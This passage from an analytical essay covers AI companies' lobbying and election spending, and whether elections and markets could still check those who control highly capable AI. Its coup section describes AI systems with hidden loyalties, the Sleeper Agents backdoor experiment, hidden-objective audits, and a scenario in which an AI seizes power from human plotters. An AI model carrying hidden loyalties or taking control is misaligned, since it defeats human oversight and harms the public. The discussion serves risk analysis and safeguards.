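Each company spent more in the third quarter than in any previous quarter. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts their combined total for the quarter at $7.5 million, but the filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different accounting method, which also makes it hard to compare the companies exactly. Meta spent $5.9 million, far more than any of them, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

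These sums are small for companies of this size. The three companies in the table spent about $15 million in nine months, equal to 0.02 per cent of what Anthropic alone raised in its stock offering. Tullock's puzzle about how little firms spend on politics applies here too.

The filings list the subjects the companies lobbied on but not always their positions. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight and cybersecurity tests of frontier models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic lobbied on child safety, a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity, and export controls, among other subjects. Nvidia also lobbied on export controls, which limit where it can sell its chips. Amodei wants those controls tightened, which could protect Americans from a hostile government and would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

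Much more money went into the election, through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, says it spent more than $63 million. Amodei personally gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

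One of the main disputes was whether Congress should set national AI rules that override state laws, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* explains. Developers would save the cost of following several sets of rules, but people in states such as California would lose protection if the national rules were weaker. The spending partly resembles Olson's organised few against the scattered many, though a wealthy organisation also supported the many. The head of one safety group told Infobae that all the money opposed regulation, but the election totals show that this is wrong.

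Spending did not reliably bring political groups the results they wanted. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Leading the Future then spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a normally safe Republican state, and she lost too. It also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship but came out in favour of state AI regulation.

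Overall, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. However, many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won without its support. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

A donor who supports a sure winner presumably wants access afterwards. Access can be enough to block a law, because 41 senators can stop most bills, while passing one usually takes 60 senators, a majority of the House and a willing president. The public may not learn what the access achieved, and even the spending is partly hidden. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

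Employees were an unexpected check on the donors. After the Bores race, many OpenAI staff objected to the political spending of the company's president, Brockman, and he dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Staff had more power here than in the Pentagon dispute, perhaps because OpenAI depends on them and Brockman could cancel the donation himself.

### Influence that costs nothing

Spending totals also leave out much of what companies do to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture regulation. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The experts worried mainly that capture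 would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that overemphasized some goals and neglected others.

This study was small, and its interviews took place before either AI super PAC existed. They recorded what experts believed about industry influence, not whether it had changed any law. But the study helps explain why companies with so much at stake spend so little on lobbyists. A company may not need to spend much more if members of Congress read its chief executive's essays.

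The 30 November statements are examples of agenda-setting, whatever the motives behind them. If lawmakers measure progress by perplexity, they will be using a measure that OpenAI chose and that companies can calculate more easily than anyone else. It might still be the best one available. Wei and colleagues recommended that government develop more technical expertise, which would let officials test the measure before relying on it. Wiblin suggests paying for that by putting money for the federal body most likely to regulate AI into a spending bill that the president could not easily veto.

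## Would elections and markets still restrain whoever controls far more capable AI?

OpenAI's staff probably had some influence over Greg Brockman's political donations because the company can't easily work without its staff. Voters, taxpayers, soldiers and customers restrain powerful people in much the same way, because they too can withhold something. Both sides of the stewardship debate rely on this. People who trust government assume that a president who loses an election has to leave, and people who trust companies assume that customers can go elsewhere. If AI could do almost all human work, including that of soldiers and researchers, a steward might have much less reason to keep any of these groups content.

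Nobody has built AI that capable, so most claims about it are forecasts. History and current events can show how elections and markets work as checks today, but they can't settle whether AI will remove those checks.

### What each steward needs from other people

| Steward | Depends on | How very capable AI might reduce the dependence (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Taxpayers | Companies that run AI pay most of the tax |
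| Government | Soldiers and police | Autonomous weapons and surveillance systems do their work |
| Government | Career officials | AI systems administer programmes and draft rules |
| Government | Voters | AI persuasion sways them, or a leader with automated forces ignores the result |
| Company | Staff | AI does the research and engineering |
| Company | Customers | The company uses its best systems itself instead of selling access |
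| Company | Investors | Profits pay for the next model |
| Company | Courts | The state cannot afford, or no longer dares, to enforce a judgment |

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to governments, suggesting that a state's need for its citizens' taxes, labour and military service may do more than elections to keep it responsive. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services.

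Suppose a government taxes earnings at 20 per cent and could spend $50 billion on schools that would raise people's earnings by $300 billion. It would get $60 billion back, so even a government that cared only about revenue would build the schools. Now suppose AI competes with educated workers, and the same schools raise earnings by only $100 billion. The government gets back $20 billion and is $30 billion worse off. Earnings still rise by twice what the schools cost, but the government needs some other reason to build them, such as wanting votes.

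Oil states are the nearest precedent, and their records vary widely. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think some autocrats, as in Oman, buy support with public services because they face credible threats of revolt. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

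That is encouraging for established democracies, though oil may be a poor guide to AI. Norway's government gets part of its revenue from oil but still needs people to run its army, courts and ministries. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce the need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials at the same time. AI might also let a government predict and stop unrest, which would remove the kind of threat that Eibl and Hertog describe.

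Companies depend on people too, although this does not always protect the public. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose job was to restrain the chief executive and hold the company to its mission, dismissed Sam Altman from that post. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within days their pressure had reversed the board's decision. If AI systems had been doing the research, the board could have ignored the threat, but a reckless chief executive could also have ignored staff who objected to an unsafe release.

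Customers can restrain a company only while selling to them is the most profitable use of its product. Suppose a company can earn $10 billion a year by selling access to a model, or $15 billion by keeping the model to itself and using it to trade shares and design drugs. It would have a reason to stop selling, and if it did, customers could no longer influence it by refusing to buy.

### Would votes be enough?

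Many people doubt that AI will replace workers on this scale. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who expect AI to take over parts of most jobs while retrained workers become more productive, as happened after earlier waves of automation. If they are right, governments will keep their taxpayers and companies will keep their staff.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, gives a different reason for optimism. It predicts that even if AI systems control much of the economy, people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could then redistribute the gains to those who lost their jobs.

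Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in that remedy, because a government that handed out most of the income from AI would gain economic leverage over its citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes. The $1,000 a year that Bernie Sanders's fund might pay would give a president little hold over anyone, but a payment that made up a family's whole income would give a president much more if officials could cut it.

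*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes), calls for legislatures to act before governments lose their incentive to look after people. But an early law helps only if later governments find it hard to repeal. The tax would also make the state depend partly on revenue from AI, which is the condition the paper warns about.

Voters may also be easier to sway. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an elite needs majority approval for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. A single elite that is unsure which policies it will want later benefits from keeping society divided, because a small shift in opinion can then produce a majority for either side. If AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides society faster. When two rival elites alternate in power, each may prefer to build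 agreement, because its opponent could win over a divided society just as easily. This theoretical result has not been tested on AI, but it suggests that having rivals may matter more than whether the persuader is a politician or a company.

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill considers the problem that advanced AI might let a country create voters. Digital minds might become citizens, or artificial wombs and robot carers might allow very rapid population growth. For this reason, he wants votes in a coalition of democracies to be fixed.

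Even an informed majority can restrain a leader only if he has to leave office when he loses an election. Today he has to leave partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to keep him in power.

### Coups that need few people

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but army and KGB units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for cooperation from such units. They forecast that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. In the selectorate model's terms, the winning coalition could shrink almost to nothing.

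They describe three ways in which this could happen, and each is open to politicians and executives alike.

| Route | A head of state might | A company leader might |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to one person | Replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal | Replace staff who would object or report him with systems that obey only him |
| Hidden loyalties | Have a developer plant them in systems that other branches of government use | Plant them in military systems that then pass the government's tests |
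| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Keep it from Congress, the courts and the opposition | Keep it inside the company and use it for hacking, strategy or weapons design |

Researchers have already trained AI models to have simple hidden behaviours, which makes hidden loyalties less fanciful than they may sound. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Responding to a date is far easier than planning a coup, so the experiment shows only that a model with a hidden behaviour can pass ordinary tests. Davidson and his co-authors add that an AI system with a hidden loyalty might pass it on to the successors it helps to build.

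They propose several safeguards. Developers should write rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, train their models to follow those rules, and have auditors look for hidden loyalties. Developers should also share their strongest systems with several groups, so that nobody has sole access. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI and oversee the leading projects more closely. They should also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would not give anyone control of the whole army.

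One experiment offers some evidence on how well audits might work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective it would not reveal, and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, while the others could also inspect its internal workings and training data. Auditors would probably need access to the same information, which companies guard closely and governments may classify.

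A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would also reopen the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit majority allowed the Pentagon to treat restrictions trained into a model as a supply-chain risk. A supplier that trained its systems to refuse a president's illegal order might lose its contracts unless Congress had required every supplier to do the same. Someone would also have to decide whether an order is illegal when it arrives, and the president's lawyers should not decide that alone.

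A coup by humans might not leave humans in charge. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to supervise it. That would give an AI with its own aims a good opportunity to take over.

A small group may not need a coup, either. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that gradual changes, such as growing inequality or a declining ability to understand what is going on, could be just as dangerous. In its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours rates some of the causes as "decently likely" but says it is very uncertain about the problem's size and its solutions. These are judgements by people who study the risk, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability.

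### One government project or several private ones?

Combining all the leading laboratories into one government project looks unwise if the danger is that one person controls the only powerful AI. Hadshar and Davidson compared the options in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found that a single project also has advantages.

A single Western project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition helps safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and publish research to look responsible.

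The effect of pooling American computing power on a race with China is harder to predict. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used for AI, in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. If five American projects split their country's share equally, each would have about as much as all of China. Pooling it could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might pool its resources too, and a project that politicians had created to beat China would be hard to pause.

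It is also uncertain whether a single project would have better information security. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target. The government could instead require several companies to meet the same standard, or give them the same protection.

The clearest difference between a single project and several rival developers concerns power. Rival developers have the expertise to notice when a competitor's systems are doing something suspicious, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models or lose customers, which spreads advanced AI more widely. A single project would have no rivals to watch it or compete for its customers, and it would work more closely with the president. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but once it was very powerful it might ignore them. Hadshar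 and Davidson therefore guess that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they stress that they are very unsure.

People who mainly fear losing control of AI may reach the opposite conclusion, because each project that builds an extremely capable system adds another chance for something to go wrong. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 per cent. A government may also be more patient than a company whose investors want a return, and it can use export and secrecy laws to keep dangerous models from spreading.

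This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the single project would be as careful as each of the five companies. If national rivalry pushed that project to take a 25 per cent risk, it would be more dangerous than all five together. A government also cannot close foreign projects as easily as domestic ones. And a well-controlled AI is still dangerous if the people who control it want to stay in power.

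Much of the disagreement is about how likely each disaster is. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a quarter but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 8 per cent would oppose the project, because it would reduce that risk by only 2 points, while someone who put it at 40 per cent would support the project for a reduction of 10 points. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many people who study it do, and they acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their answer.

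They also think the design of the projects matters more than their number. A single public project might do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share its models with competing companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies might need approval from a central body before training a much more capable system. Either arrangement would keep some of the safety benefits of central control without giving one group the whole business, but would require a competent government.

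### Would any developer get that far ahead?

Many of these scenarios assume that one project will leave the others far behind. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the usual term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage", to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead, and points out that belief in such a lead drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

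Recent history supports the sceptics. OpenAI looked unbeatable until autumn 2025, when Google's models outperformed its own, and by spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). An essay at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that a leader's progress often helps its rivals catch up, because knowledge spreads. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

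Costs could still reduce the industry to one company. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more question with it is cheap, and a similar cost structure made railways monopolies. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the comparison. They argue that companies now compete mainly to build the best virtual environments for models to practise in, so the extra training data a leader gets from having more users doesn't give it a lasting advantage. Forethought's note adds that if training costs $50 billion and sales bring in $120 billion, two companies could split the sales and both make a profit.

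The best reply to the sceptics is that AI may soon do much of the research. Suppose it makes research 12 times faster for both a leader and a rival one month behind. The rival is still a month behind, but that month is now worth a year of progress at the old speed. The leader might also stop publishing its discoveries and selling its best models, which would close off two of the ways rivals have caught up. But factories, weapons and armies take time to build, even when the designs arrive quickly.

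AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines this kind of close race. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had one dominant American company, but in the new one two rivals are only a month behind the leader. Although the scenario is fiction written to explore a possibility, it shows that even forecasters who expect very fast progress take seriously the idea that no company will pull far ahead.

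Governments could also try to keep the lead small. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading developer to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also have to sell its rivals any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective compute used to train its best one.

Doubts that anyone will gain a decisive lead in AI weaken the fear that one company or government will overpower everyone else. They do much less to weaken the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because governments would still need fewer taxpayers and soldiers if ten equally matched companies all sold AI that could replace workers. A president could also buy loyal systems from any of the ten companies that agreed to make them. To reject that argument, a sceptic has to show that AI will not replace most human work, or that democracies can do without the bargaining power that work gives people.

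### Legal force and the duty to leave office

If the old checks weaken, a government has a shorter path to unlimited power than a company. It already commands the army and police, can tax and imprison people, and could lawfully spend public money on automated forces. A company leader who wanted to rule a country would first have to deceive or overpower the state.

The state might also take over before the company got that far. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* forecasts that governments will be less willing to accept a developer's limits on military use once its models become strategically indispensable. By contrast, 75 per cent of the 350 experts CFR surveyed predicted that organisations outside government would gain leverage over the state, and almost 70 per cent thought frontier AI laboratories would be the most powerful of these by 2035. These are only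 predictions, and they concern leverage over the state, which is much less than control of it.

A company leader is in one respect harder to stop than a president. A president's term ends on a known date, and if he stays on after it, every soldier, judge and foreign government can see that he is breaking the law. They can act together more easily because they all know when to refuse his orders. A chief executive has no such term and no public duty to give up power. If his company's AI gradually took over most of a country's work, he might never break a law, and there would be no particular day on which everyone knew they had to act.

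This advantage of elected government lasts only while a leader needs people who might refuse his orders. If AI systems control the weapons and obey one man, he can stay in office even though everyone knows he should have left. Congress would therefore need to set rules on whom military AI obeys before the armed forces come to depend on it.

A president and a company leader could also work together, with the president supplying legal authority and the company leader supplying AI with hidden loyalties. Bostrom's open-investment model would not prevent this, because the courts that protect its shareholders need officials willing to enforce their rulings. Buying military AI from several independent suppliers would make such a plot harder, since the president would need help from more than one of them. Excluding Anthropic from defence work slightly weakened this safeguard.
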